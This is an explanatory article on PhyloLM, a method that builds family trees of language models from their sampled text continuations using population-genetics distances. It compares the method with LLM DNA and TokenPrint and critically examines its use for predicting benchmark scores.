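# PhyloLM: inferring family trees of language models from their outputs

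## How PhyloLM measures distance and builds a tree

PhyloLM is a method for estimating how closely related large language models are, using only the text they produce. Most developers make a new language model by altering an existing one, and many publish the result without saying which model they started from. PhyloLM gives a set of models the same short pieces of text to continue, measures how often their continuations match, and uses tools from population genetics to draw a family tree from the measurements. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri introduced the method in a 2024 preprint, *PhyloLM*, and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

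*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and traced family trees from what uploaders had declared. A single IBM model had 146 recorded descendants, in a tree five generations deep. Such trees omit any relationship that uploaders did not declare. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on the site and found more than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation empty.

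A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, further on new data. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it learns to produce similar text without needing the other's weights. Developers often leave both undocumented, according to *LLM DNA*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026. But both tend to leave the new model with probabilities that resemble the old model's, so outputs might show how the two are related.

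### The genetic analogy

Population geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in each. Yax and colleagues treat a language model as the population, a fixed prompt as the gene, and the beginning of the model's continuation as the allele. One sampled continuation, called a probe, corresponds to one individual from the population. The analogy works well statistically because a population has some probability P(a|g) of showing allele *a* at gene *g*, just as a model has some probability of producing continuation *a* after prompt *g*.

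Every model has to get the same prompts because texts that models generate freely soon stop being comparable. Yax and colleagues give the example of one text that begins "I like chocolate" and another that begins "I prefer ice cream". Both start from the empty text and continue it with "I", so they share that gene and that allele. They also share the gene "I", but with different alleles, "like" and "prefer". After that, the preceding text differs, so every later token belongs to a gene that the other text lacks.

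The genetic analogy fits inheritance less well. Organisms copy their genes, whereas a model computes its continuations afresh from its weights, and one round of fine-tuning can change many of them at once. These changes may not be random either. Laufer and colleagues compared the metadata of related models (licence, language, task and similar labels) and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, each model would resemble the parent more than it resembled the other. This evidence is only suggestive because it concerns labels rather than outputs, but developers do fine-tune for similar purposes, so outputs probably drift together too.

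Some models also have several parents, because developers can merge models by combining their weights, and no tree can show that. In biology, the common ancestor of two living species is normally extinct. But Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, is in the same dataset as the models that others made from it, and a standard tree-drawing program puts both the ancestor and its descendants at the tips.

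### From prompts to alleles

Yax and colleagues built two sets of genes. The "math" set comes from open-web-math, a collection of mathematical text from the web, and the "code" set comes from MBXP, a collection of programming problems with solutions. They picked lines at random and cut each one at a random point between the 20th and the 100th character, leaving a fragment for the models to continue.

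A useful gene has to be neither too predictable nor too open. Almost every model will continue "May the force be with" with "you", so that gene does not help distinguish them. If a prompt is so open that no two models ever give the same continuation, every pair looks equally unrelated. Fragment length is a compromise between these two problems. Yax and colleagues also wanted text that the models had not memorised, and argued that recent test sets should be absent from training data. That argument suits MBXP better than open-web-math, which comes from ordinary web pages. One open-web-math gene, "Thank you for visiting nature", looks like a website's standard greeting. Familiar text is a problem only if it makes the continuations uniform, and sample alleles from the preprint show that they varied on this gene. Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B are open models from Meta, and GPT-4 is a closed model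 from OpenAI.

| Gene | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Thank you for visiting nature` | `gift` | `tour` | `You'` |
| `# In observing a Tetrahedron` | `In o` | `In o` | `A te` |
| `# Propositional Logic` | `Prop` | `/Mis` | `Prop` |
| `# string.replace.regex` (new line) `Synt` | `akti` | `acti` | `ax:` |
| `let sortedArr = arr.sort` | `((a,` | `{ a,` | `((a,` |

Each model continues each gene N times. Yax and colleagues sampled these continuations at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before each token is drawn. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a lower temperature shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. At 0.7, a 75% to 25% split between two tokens becomes roughly 83% to 17%. The distances therefore describe somewhat sharpened versions of the models, and Yax and colleagues did not test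 how other temperatures would change the distances.

An allele is the first four characters of the continuation. PhyloLM uses characters rather than the first token because models differ in their tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. After "The president of the US is Joe", one model may produce "Biden" as a single token and another may produce "Bi" and then "den". Comparing first tokens would count these as different alleles, while the first four characters are "Bide" in both cases. PhyloLM has each model generate at least four tokens, which guarantees at least four characters. This loses some detail, since "Prop" could be the start of "Proposition" or "Properties".

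The rule accounts for tokenizer differences only in the output. When a prompt ends mid-word, the tokenizer may split the fragment in a way that rarely appeared in the model's training data. This probably explains why both Llama models continued "Synt" toward "syntactic", although the obvious completion in a programming manual is "Syntax". Some of the similarity PhyloLM measures between models may therefore come from similar tokenizers. This is not entirely a drawback for tracing ancestry, since a fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's tokenizer.

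### The similarity and the distance

Once the probes are in, P(a|g) is simply the share of a model's probes on gene *g* that gave allele *a*. The similarity S between models A and B, and the distance D, are

$$S(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_A(a|g)\,P_B(a|g)}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_A(a|g)^2\right)\left(\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_B(a|g)^2\right)}},\qquad D(A,B)=-\ln S(A,B).$$

The geneticist Masatoshi Nei proposed this distance in 1972. The numerator grows when both models often produce the same allele for the same gene. The denominator scales the result so that S lies between 0 (no allele in common) and 1 (identical frequencies). S is also the cosine of the angle between the two models' frequency vectors, which have one entry for each combination of gene and allele.

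A small example with two genes shows the arithmetic. On gene 1, model A gives "vote" in 75% of its probes and "this" in 25%, and model B gives each in 50%. On gene 2, A always gives "temp", while B gives "temp" half the time and "func" the other half. The numerator is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5 for gene 1, plus 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for gene 2, which makes 1. The squared frequencies of A add up to 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 1 = 1.625, and those of B to 4 × 0.25 = 1. So

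$$S=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.625\times 1}}\approx 0.78,\qquad D\approx 0.24.$$

Predictable genes count more in this calculation because the formula sums over all genes before dividing. Gene 2, which A always completes the same way, contributes 1 of A's total of 1.625. A gene that every model always completes in the same way adds 1 to all three sums and pushes every similarity towards 1. A gene with twenty equally likely continuations adds at most 0.05 to the numerator, when two models agree perfectly. A few overly predictable prompts can therefore harm a gene set more than a few overly open ones.

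The logarithm is justified in biology because, if new mutations arise at a steady rate, S falls exponentially with the time since two populations separated, so D grows in proportion to that time. Language models don't change at a steady rate, and a week of intensive fine-tuning may change a model more than a year of minor updates. For language models, D therefore measures how different the outputs are and reflects the models' history only indirectly.

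### How many genes and how many probes

The computation needed to run PhyloLM on a model is proportional to the number of genes, G, times the number of probes per gene, N. To choose G and N, Yax and colleagues tested PhyloLM on five of OpenAI's smallest models, with G between 16 and 256 and N between 8 and 128. For each combination, they drew eight separate sets of genes, computed the similarities from each set, and measured how much the results varied. The results varied less as G grew, but N made almost no difference.

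An estimate can have low scatter and still be wrong. With very few probes, two models will seldom give the same continuation even if their probabilities are much alike, so every pair consistently looks unrelated. Yax and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which compared estimates from smaller samples with one based on a separate set of 2,048 genes and 128 probes. In this test, the number of probes mattered a good deal. For any given number of probes, adding genes helped up to a point and then hardly at all. They settled on 128 genes and 32 probes, or 4,096 short queries per model, which takes far fewer tokens than a standard benchmark. At that setting, they estimated the remaining scatter in S at about 0.04.

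A short derivation shows where the levelling-off comes from. Suppose a model's true probability for some continuation is *p*, and *f* is its frequency among N probes. On average *f* equals *p*, but *f*² averages *p*² + *p*(1−*p*)/N, because chance variation in either direction raises the mean of a square. Let *q* be the sum of the squared true probabilities over all continuations of a gene. The sampled sum of squares then averages

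$$q+\frac{1-q}{N}.$$

The numerator of S has no such surplus, since it multiplies frequencies from two independent samples. Two samples from the same model therefore score about *q* / (*q* + (1−*q*)/N) instead of 1. With five equally likely continuations, *q* = 0.2, and the score is about 0.67 at N = 8, 0.89 at N = 32 and 0.97 at N = 128. Adding more genes does not correct this, because every gene has the surplus. The 0.04 does not include this error either, because it measures the scatter between repeated estimates, not an error they all share.

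Geneticists met the same problem decades ago, with loci (positions in the genome) corresponding to prompts and individual organisms to probes. *Sampling variances of heterozygosity and genetic distance* (1974) separated the sampling error of Nei's distance due to the choice of loci from the error due to the choice of individuals at each locus. *Drift variances of heterozygosity and genetic distance in transient states* showed that reliable estimates need a large number of loci, much as Yax and colleagues found for genes. In *Estimation of average heterozygosity and genetic distance from a small number of individuals* (1978), Nei derived unbiased formulae to correct the systematic error and showed that a few individuals are enough when the distance is large and the populations vary little internally. Closely related models with varied output are therefore harder to compare, which matters when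 searching for a model's parent.

For probes, the correction replaces each gene's sampled sum of squares, *s*, with (N*s* − 1)/(N − 1). With *q* = 0.2 and N = 32, the sampled sum averages 0.225, and the correction brings that average back to 0.2. PhyloLM does not use the correction. Both the pseudocode in the preprint and the code of the public web tool, which Daetheys posted on Hugging Face (*PhyloLM / phylogeny.py*), put raw frequencies into the formula. The omission does not show in the tool's similarity matrix, because the diagonal compares each sample with itself and is therefore exactly 1. The correction would require no extra queries, but a corrected similarity can by chance be slightly above 1, which makes the distance negative.

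The error adds one term to the distance D for each of the two models, equal to ½ ln(1 + (1−*q*)/(*q*N)), with *q* averaged over the genes. At N = 32, the term is about 0.06 for a model with *q* = 0.2 and about 0.015 for one with *q* = 0.5. Two models with varied output therefore appear roughly 0.12 further apart than they are, while the error is much smaller for two predictable models. Distances from runs with different numbers of probes are not directly comparable, and a fixed threshold for calling two models "related" would be unreliable.

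### From distances to a tree

The result so far is a table with a distance for every pair of models. Yax and colleagues turned this table into a dendrogram, a tree diagram in which the length of the path between two leaves represents the distance between two models. They used neighbour joining, a method that Naruya Saitou and Nei published in 1987.

An obvious way to build a tree would be to join the two closest models, then the next closest, and so on. This goes wrong when some models have changed much more than others. Consider four models with these distances:

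| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 5 | – | 6 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 6 | – | 5 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 5 | – |

A and C are the closest pair, at 3. Neighbour joining does not pair them, because it also takes into account how far each model is from all the others. For *n* models it computes

$$Q(i,j)=(n-2)\,d(i,j)-\sum_k d(i,k)-\sum_k d(j,k)$$

and joins the pair with the lowest value. The distances from A add up to 14, as do those from C, while B and D each have a total of 20. So Q(A,C) = 2 × 3 − 14 − 14 = −22, and Q(A,B) = 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24. C and D also score −24, and every other pair scores −22. The method pairs A with B and C with D.

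Fitting branch lengths shows that this answer is right. A and B meet at one fork and C and D at another, with a branch of length 1 between the forks. A and C have branches of length 1, and B and D have branches of length 4. The path from A to B is then 1 + 4 = 5, from A to C 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and from B to D 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. The other three distances fit as well. B and D are far from their forks, as a heavily fine-tuned model might be, and A and C are close only because their branches are short.

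With more than four models, the procedure replaces the pair it has just joined with their fork, computes the distance from the fork to each remaining model, and finds the next pair to join. It repeats these steps until the tree is complete.

Neighbour joining also handles the small-sample error well. That error adds a fixed amount to all of a given model's distances, which lowers Q equally for every pair and leaves the order of the pairs unchanged. For instance, adding 1 to each of B's distances in the table lowers all six values of Q by 2. Using too few probes therefore lengthens the branches that end in a model but does not, on average, change which models the tree groups together. Random scatter can still change the grouping, and the longer branches make an ancestor harder to recognise. A base model that is the true ancestor of others in the set should have a branch of length zero, placing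 it right at a fork, but the sampling error gives it a short branch of its own, so it looks like another relative.

The tree has no root, so it does not by itself show which model came first. Drawing software can add a root, but its placement is unreliable. Yax and colleagues left the root out of most of their trees after one was put in the wrong place in a test with known ancestry. Neighbour joining also produces a tree from any table of distances, even one that no tree fits. Merged models or overlapping training data may well produce such a table. Yax and colleagues therefore use the dendrogram as a visual aid and the table of similarities for detail. Their public tool, *PhyloLM*, displays both for the math genes, and visitors can add models from Hugging Face to the comparison.

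## Tests on models whose ancestry is documented

The way to check PhyloLM's trees is to run it on models whose developers have disclosed what they built on. Yax and colleagues did this most strictly with nine models from the Mistral family. Four of the nine are ancestors of the other five:

| Ancestor, fine-tuned from Mistral 7B | Models fine-tuned from that ancestor |
|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | TenyxChat, MedChat3.5 |
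| OpenHermes 2.5 | NeuralHermes 2.5, H4rmoniousAnthea |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | DocsGPT |

The researchers ran PhyloLM on only the five models in the right-hand column. The trees from the math genes and the code genes both had the documented shape. The math tree also had the correct root, Mistral 7B, but the code tree had its root at one of the later forks. Neighbour joining does not produce a root, so the root's position in either tree is not evidence for or against PhyloLM.

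That leaves the tree's shape, and getting it right once with five leaves proves little. Five leaves can form only 15 different trees in which three branches meet at every fork, so a random guess would be right one time in 15. The results from the code genes add some support, but less than a test on new models would, because they come from the same five models. All five also have the same size and base model. PhyloLM therefore had to separate close relatives, which made the test harder in one respect, but the test doesn't show whether the method works on merged models or models with different tokenizers. A convincing test would cover dozens of documented trees and report how often PhyloLM got the shape wrong.

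### Ancestors among the leaves

Yax and colleagues left out the four ancestors because the method assumes that ancestors are extinct, so it would have placed them as leaves of the tree, like their descendants. Mistral 7B and Zephyr, for example, would both have appeared to descend from a third model.

Branch lengths could in principle identify the parent. If A and B both come from P and changed independently, the path from A to B passes through P, and D(A,B) equals D(P,A) + D(P,B). The length of P's own branch is

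$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D(P,A)+D(P,B)-D(A,B)\right],$$

which is then zero. But suppose that A and B are each 0.5 from P and only 0.6 from each other, because both developers trained their models to follow instructions. P's branch is now 0.2 long, and P looks like a cousin of its own descendants. Taking more probes would not fix this, since the distances themselves are accurate. Laufer and colleagues' finding that sibling models have more similar metadata than parent and child suggests that such convergence may be common. Yax and colleagues advise readers to go by the relative distances between models and not to treat the forks as historical events.

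### The tree of 125 models

The paper ignores the assumption about ancestors in its large tree. This tree contains 111 open models, with 70 million to 180 billion parameters, and 14 models from OpenAI. All are completion models, so a user can give them an exact text to continue, with nothing added around it. Models available only through a chat interface are in a separate tree.

On the math genes, four families formed clear clusters: Llama, Mistral, Qwen (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and Bloom (from an international research collaboration). The Llama cluster also split by version and size. Some finer relationships also matched the documentation. The software company Databricks made its three Dolly models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of research models. Each Dolly model was more similar than average to the Pythia model it came from.

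PhyloLM did not cleanly separate Pythia from OPT (from Meta), GPT-3 and Falcon (from Abu Dhabi). No developer has documented any transfer of weights between these families. Yax and colleagues attribute the mixing to shared web data, since OPT, Pythia and the Falcon-RW models were all trained on some version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They suggest that the smaller GPT-3 models were too.

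This is plausible, but they offered the explanation after seeing the tree and did not test it. The first Llama models also got most of their training text from Common Crawl but formed their own cluster, so a shared source of web pages cannot be the whole explanation. The grouping also depends on which genes are used. On the code genes, Pythia had a distinct branch, and OPT resembled little besides the older GPT-3 models.

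Some documented relatives looked surprisingly distant. On the code genes, Falcon-7B was closer to Falcon-40B, a larger model with separate weights, than to its own fine-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. The smallest Qwen1.5 chat model resembled almost no other model in the set, perhaps because fine-tuning had erased much of what its base model had learned. Yax and colleagues read these patterns off shaded similarity matrices. Their preprint does not report how many models the method placed in the right family, so it gives no error rate for the large tree.

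Compressed models provide a cleaner check because their origin is known. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Yax and colleagues compared Qwen1.5 chat models in six sizes with three quantized copies of each. The 8-bit copy made with a technique called GPTQ was always the closest to the original, followed closely by the 4-bit GPTQ copy. A 4-bit copy made with another technique, AWQ, was much further away. Copies of larger models stayed closer to their originals. PhyloLM's distances therefore respond sensibly to the amount of damage, but they also depend on the model's size, which is another reason to distrust a single distance threshold for relatedness.

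### A comparison with LLM DNA

*LLM DNA* reports error rates, which are missing for the large tree, and compares PhyloLM with its own method. In that method, each model answers 600 prompts from six benchmarks. A separate language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The method joins the 600 lists end to end and multiplies them by a random matrix, which reduces them to 128 numbers while roughly preserving the distances between models. This method can use the content of whole answers, whereas PhyloLM uses only four characters.

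The test drew on 305 models and used 83 pairs that Hugging Face records as related and 83 random pairs that it treated as unrelated. A classifier trained on 80% of the pairs and predicted whether the rest were related. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
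| Call models related if they share an organisation | 0.593 | 0.606 |
| PhyloLM distances with a classifier | 0.742 | 0.788 |
| LLM DNA with a classifier | 0.919 | 0.979 |

The test set contains only about 33 pairs, so the difference in accuracy is roughly six pairs. The figures are averages over five runs, and PhyloLM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.058 between runs. LLM DNA is probably better at this task, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

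The task is also easier than tracing a model's parent. Two models picked at random from 305, released by 153 organisations, will usually differ in family, tokenizer and training data. An investigator more often has to choose between a parent, its siblings and other models from the same developer. Popular base models may also appear in many documented pairs but few random ones, so a classifier could gain some accuracy by recognising these models without learning anything about relationships.

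PhyloLM was also at a disadvantage because of how the classifier used its distances. For each model, the classifier received a list of distances to the other models in the training set, and it had to learn from about 130 pairs what those lists implied, instead of simply judging whether the distance between two models was small. Yax and colleagues did not propose such a classifier. A more direct test would rank the pairs by PhyloLM similarity and compute the AUC from that ranking.

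An appendix repeats the comparison on models that share Qwen's tokenizer, using exact tokens instead of PhyloLM's four characters. PhyloLM had an accuracy of 0.755 and an AUC of 0.760, against 0.834 and 0.926 for LLM DNA. The results for random guessing imply that about 68% of these pairs were related, so always answering "related" would have given an accuracy of about 0.68. PhyloLM's accuracy was not far above that, with a standard deviation of 0.136. *LLM DNA* cautions that this version of PhyloLM differs slightly from the original and that detecting relationships is not PhyloLM's main purpose.

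*LLM DNA* lists 15 pairs of models that its method called related although Hugging Face records no link between them, and argues that many such cases reflect gaps in the records. Nine of the pairs match one Qwen model with another, often from a different generation, and shared training data could explain those matches as well as shared weights could. A missing record seems a less likely explanation for the match between Falcon-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which come from different developers.

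*LLM DNA* also fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on increasing amounts of mathematical text. Ten examples moved it a distance of 0.69 from the original, and 10,000 moved it only 0.80. Distance is therefore a poor measure of how much fine-tuning a model has had. Some of the 0.69 may come from the method's sampling of answers, since two runs of an unchanged model would probably differ too. The experiment did not measure that difference.

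### Shared data and shared weights

If OPT, Pythia and GPT-3 appear close because of their web training data, models can look related without inheriting anything from each other. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how strong this effect can be in *TokenPrint*. They gave 32 open models 250 short prompts, many of them factual ("The capital of France is"), and recorded the 20 tokens that each model ranked as most likely to come next. The score for two models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over the prompts. The main results use rankings computed slightly before the model's last layer, which requires access to its weights.

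Common tokens can appear on both lists whatever the prompt, especially if the models share a tokenizer. Wu and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt. They subtracted this estimate to get the corrected score.

| Relationship | Pairs | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately on identical data | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
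| Fine-tune and its documented base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes of model from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known link | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The pairs in the first two rows are too few and too similar to establish that identical data makes two models more alike than fine-tuning does, though the scores suggest it. The first row has three pairs, all of Pythia models, and the second has three distillations of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek made these by training existing Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 had produced. The distilled models' scores against their base models are 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29.

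Ordinary fine-tuning can change a model much less. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version score 0.81, the highest of any pair, yet the pair counts towards the third row. Moving it to the second row would raise the second row's mean to about 0.50 and reverse the order of the two means. A 4-bit copy of the instruction-tuned model scores 0.82 against the original, so compression can alter the lists about as much as fine-tuning does. The table still shows that separately trained models can be as similar as a heavily retrained model and its base.

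The Pythia models share a tokenizer and a training procedure as well as their data, so Wu and colleagues compared them with other models trained on the same text collection, the Pile. At the final output, the corrected score between Pythia models was 0.43. It was also 0.43 between Pythia and RWKV, which has a different kind of architecture, and 0.35 between Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another organisation and uses a different tokenizer. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15. This is good evidence that the data itself has a recognisable effect on a model.

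Two models might also give similar answers because both know the right ones, but this cannot be the main reason early in training. After 0.7% of their training, two Pythia models already had a corrected score of 0.25, although the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. In Wu and colleagues' regression on the 32 models, two models from the same family scored 0.103 higher than two from different families, for a given difference in ability and size. Models of similar ability resembled each other more, but a gap in ability identified families no better than chance (AUC 0.49). The measure of ability came from 121 of the same 250 prompts, so a separate test of ability would make the control stronger.

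OPT and Pythia, which PhyloLM had mixed together, scored between 0.34 and 0.37 in *TokenPrint*, while Qwen and Pythia base models scored between 0.14 and 0.18. This supports Yax and colleagues' general explanation that overlapping training data makes model families appear more closely related, but it does not show that Common Crawl in particular is responsible.

The practical question is whether such scores can pick out a model's parent. For five R1 distillations, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidates by similarity:

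| Distilled model | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | **Qwen2.5-32B** (0.57) |
| R1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | **Llama-3.1-8B** (0.29) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** (0.31) | R1-Qwen-14B (0.24) |
| R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen-32B (0.47) | **Qwen2.5-14B** (0.46) |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** (0.26) |

The true base, in bold, was in the top two every time but came first only once. That one success is weaker evidence than it seems because the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base model, an obvious rival, was not among the candidates. A ranking also puts some model first even when the true base is missing. When Wu and colleagues removed the true base, a model from the same developer came first in all five cases. Such rankings can therefore narrow the search for a model's parent but cannot confirm it on their own.

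*TokenPrint* also reports a baseline based on PhyloLM, which had an AUC of 0.765 for telling families apart on 26 models, against 0.942 for *TokenPrint*'s own score. This is not a direct test of PhyloLM, because the baseline uses different prompts, exact token probabilities instead of sampled four-character alleles, and a different formula. The baseline's formula, the Bhattacharyya overlap, sums √(P_A P_B) over tokens, whereas PhyloLM sums the products P_A P_B and then normalises the sum. If two models both give one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, the first token counts 90 times as much as the second in the baseline and 8,100 times as much in PhyloLM's numerator.

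Distillation also makes ancestry harder to infer, because it passes on behaviour but not weights. Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, a large model from R1's developer. The Llama-based distillation agreed with V3's most frequent first token on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for an instruction-tuned Llama made from the same base. Distillation had apparently made its outputs more like those of DeepSeek's models. But Qwen3-14B, which is not one of the R1 distillations, agreed on 86%, so high agreement alone does not identify a distilled model.

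Wu and colleagues state as a proposition that a score computed only from outputs cannot distinguish inherited weights from separate training on similar data if both lead to the same outputs. GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B come close to this case. Their developers trained them separately on overlapping web text, but they score 0.40, about the same as the R1 distillations and their bases. The same limit applies to PhyloLM, where a small distance between two models is evidence that they share weights, data or both. Finding out which requires other evidence, such as the weights themselves or training records.

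## Predicting benchmark scores from the distances

The source of a similarity, whether shared weights or shared data, matters less for estimating a model's capability. If a new model completes text much as several strong models do, it is probably strong too. Yax and colleagues tested whether PhyloLM could predict a model's scores on standard benchmarks without running the benchmarks on it.

### The experiment

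Yax and colleagues compressed each model's row in the similarity table into 15 components, each a combination of the original numbers. They then trained a regression to predict the model's score from these components. Its last step is a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number z into one between 0 and 1, so the output can represent the share of correct answers.

PhyloLM trains the regression on all model families but one, predicts the scores of the family left out, and repeats this for every family. Leaving out whole families matters because models fine-tuned from the same base often have similar scores. A regression trained on OpenChat 3.5 could do well on its descendant TenyxChat by repeating OpenChat's score. Captions in the preprint's appendix make it less clear that whole families were left out. They use the name "leave-one-family-out" but describe leaving out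 only the model being predicted, which would be a much easier test.

The scores came mainly from a Hugging Face leaderboard that covered six benchmarks. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true scores, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Math genes | Code genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 97 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
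| HellaSwag | Choosing the likely continuation of an everyday scene | 103 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 103 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 102 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 96 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 102 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

PhyloLM reports a mean correlation of 0.68 over the 12 combinations of benchmark and gene set. The code genes predicted GSM8K slightly better than the math genes, so the regression seems to reflect general ability more than skill in the genes' subject. A significance test on the 12 correlations gave p < 0.001, but the test treated them as independent even though they come from largely the same models and the benchmarks overlap in what they measure.

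### Correlation and error

A constant error in the predictions doesn't change their correlation with the actual scores. If three models score 40, 50 and 60 and the predictions are 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is ten points too low. Predictions of 49, 50 and 51 would also have a correlation of 1, although they greatly understate the differences between the models.

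The same problem affects the claim that the distances explain about 48% of the variance in scores. That figure is the average of the squared correlations, so it describes how well the predictions would do after the best possible rescaling, which requires knowing the true scores. A stricter measure uses the predictions as they stand:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

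where $y_i$ is a true score, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the mean true score. For the predictions of 30, 40 and 50, this gives 1 − 300/200 = −0.5, which is worse than predicting the mean for every model. The preprint gives neither this measure nor the average error in points.

Even with ideal rescaling, a correlation of 0.68 leaves errors about 73% as large as those from predicting the mean every time. The errors are 47% as large for MMLU with the math genes and 90% as large for TruthfulQA, so the distances are nearly useless for predicting TruthfulQA scores.

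### Predictions within a family

The high correlation on MMLU could come mostly from differences between families. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25. Some older models score barely above that, such as Bloom's versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters, at 26.5 and 26.2. Google's Gemma 7B scores 66.0, and Qwen 72B scores 77.3. A regression that could only tell weak families from strong ones would still get a high correlation.

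To check whether the regression was only predicting one score for each family, Yax and colleagues computed the correlations separately within each of nine families. The 108 correlations had a mean of 0.64. A regression that predicted one score per family could not have ordered the models within a family, so the distances must reflect more than average differences between families.

The individual correlations are much less reliable than their mean. Nearly half of them come from only five to eight models, and with five models a correlation has to be about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The Bloom family has five models, one of which is 25 times the size of the next largest. A single outlier like that can produce a correlation near 1.

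Some of the low correlations can be explained by problems with the benchmark scores rather than the distances. With the code genes, the correlations on MMLU were close to zero for Pythia and OPT, but these older models score so close to the guessing level that there is little to predict. The GPT family's near-zero correlations on HellaSwag probably reflect bad data. The preprint's methods section excludes closed models from this experiment, but its results include up to 12 OpenAI models. The scores for these models came from other evaluations, which did not all prompt the models in the same way. The preprint lists a HellaSwag score of 22.8 for OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter davinci, below the 25 expected from guessing, and 43.5 for the much smaller ada.

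### Parameter count as a baseline

Model size is the obvious alternative explanation for the results within families. Larger models in a family usually score higher, and they may also complete text more like large models from other families, which would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that models of similar ability resemble each other. The distances might then be an indirect measure of parameter count, which developers of open models normally publish.

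The preprint does not compare PhyloLM with parameter count or any other simple predictor, but it lists enough sizes and HellaSwag scores for a rough check on six families. The last column below is the correlation between HellaSwag score and the logarithm of the parameter count. Parameter count gains no advantage from fitting, because this correlation is calculated directly from the sizes and scores.

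| Family | Models | PhyloLM, math genes | PhyloLM, code genes | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Pythia | 11 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Falcon | 6 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Qwen | 18 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.56 | below 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | 14 | 0.79 | below 0.1 | 0.48 |

Parameter count predicted scores better than PhyloLM in five of the six families, and it requires no queries. The exception is Mistral, where 12 of the 14 models have 7 billion parameters, so size can explain little. The math genes still reached 0.79 for this family, which suggests that the distances contain some information beyond size. But the code genes had almost no predictive power, and most of the variation in scores comes from one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which scores 75.6 while the others score between 83.2 and 87.5.

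Size alone would predict scores less well across families. The largest Bloom model has 176 billion parameters but scores 30.8 on MMLU, less than half of Gemma 7B's score. PhyloLM may well have an advantage here, because a new model's outputs can show whether it resembles the stronger, more recent families. A fair baseline would combine parameter count with the amount of training text or the release date, both of which also separate Bloom from Gemma.

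### What the prediction saves

PhyloLM's main attraction as a predictor is that it uses about a twelfth as many tokens as running MMLU, which Yax and colleagues round to a tenth. It sends each model 4,096 queries of about 20 tokens, or roughly 82,000 tokens in total. They estimate that MMLU takes about 14,000 queries of 70 tokens, or 980,000 tokens.

But running a twelfth of MMLU costs the same. That is about 1,170 questions, and if they are a random selection, the standard error of the score is at most

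$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1170}}\approx 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. The MMLU scores in the experiment range from about 23 to 77. If their standard deviation is around 15 points, a correlation of 0.88 leaves a typical error of about 7 points, even after ideal rescaling.

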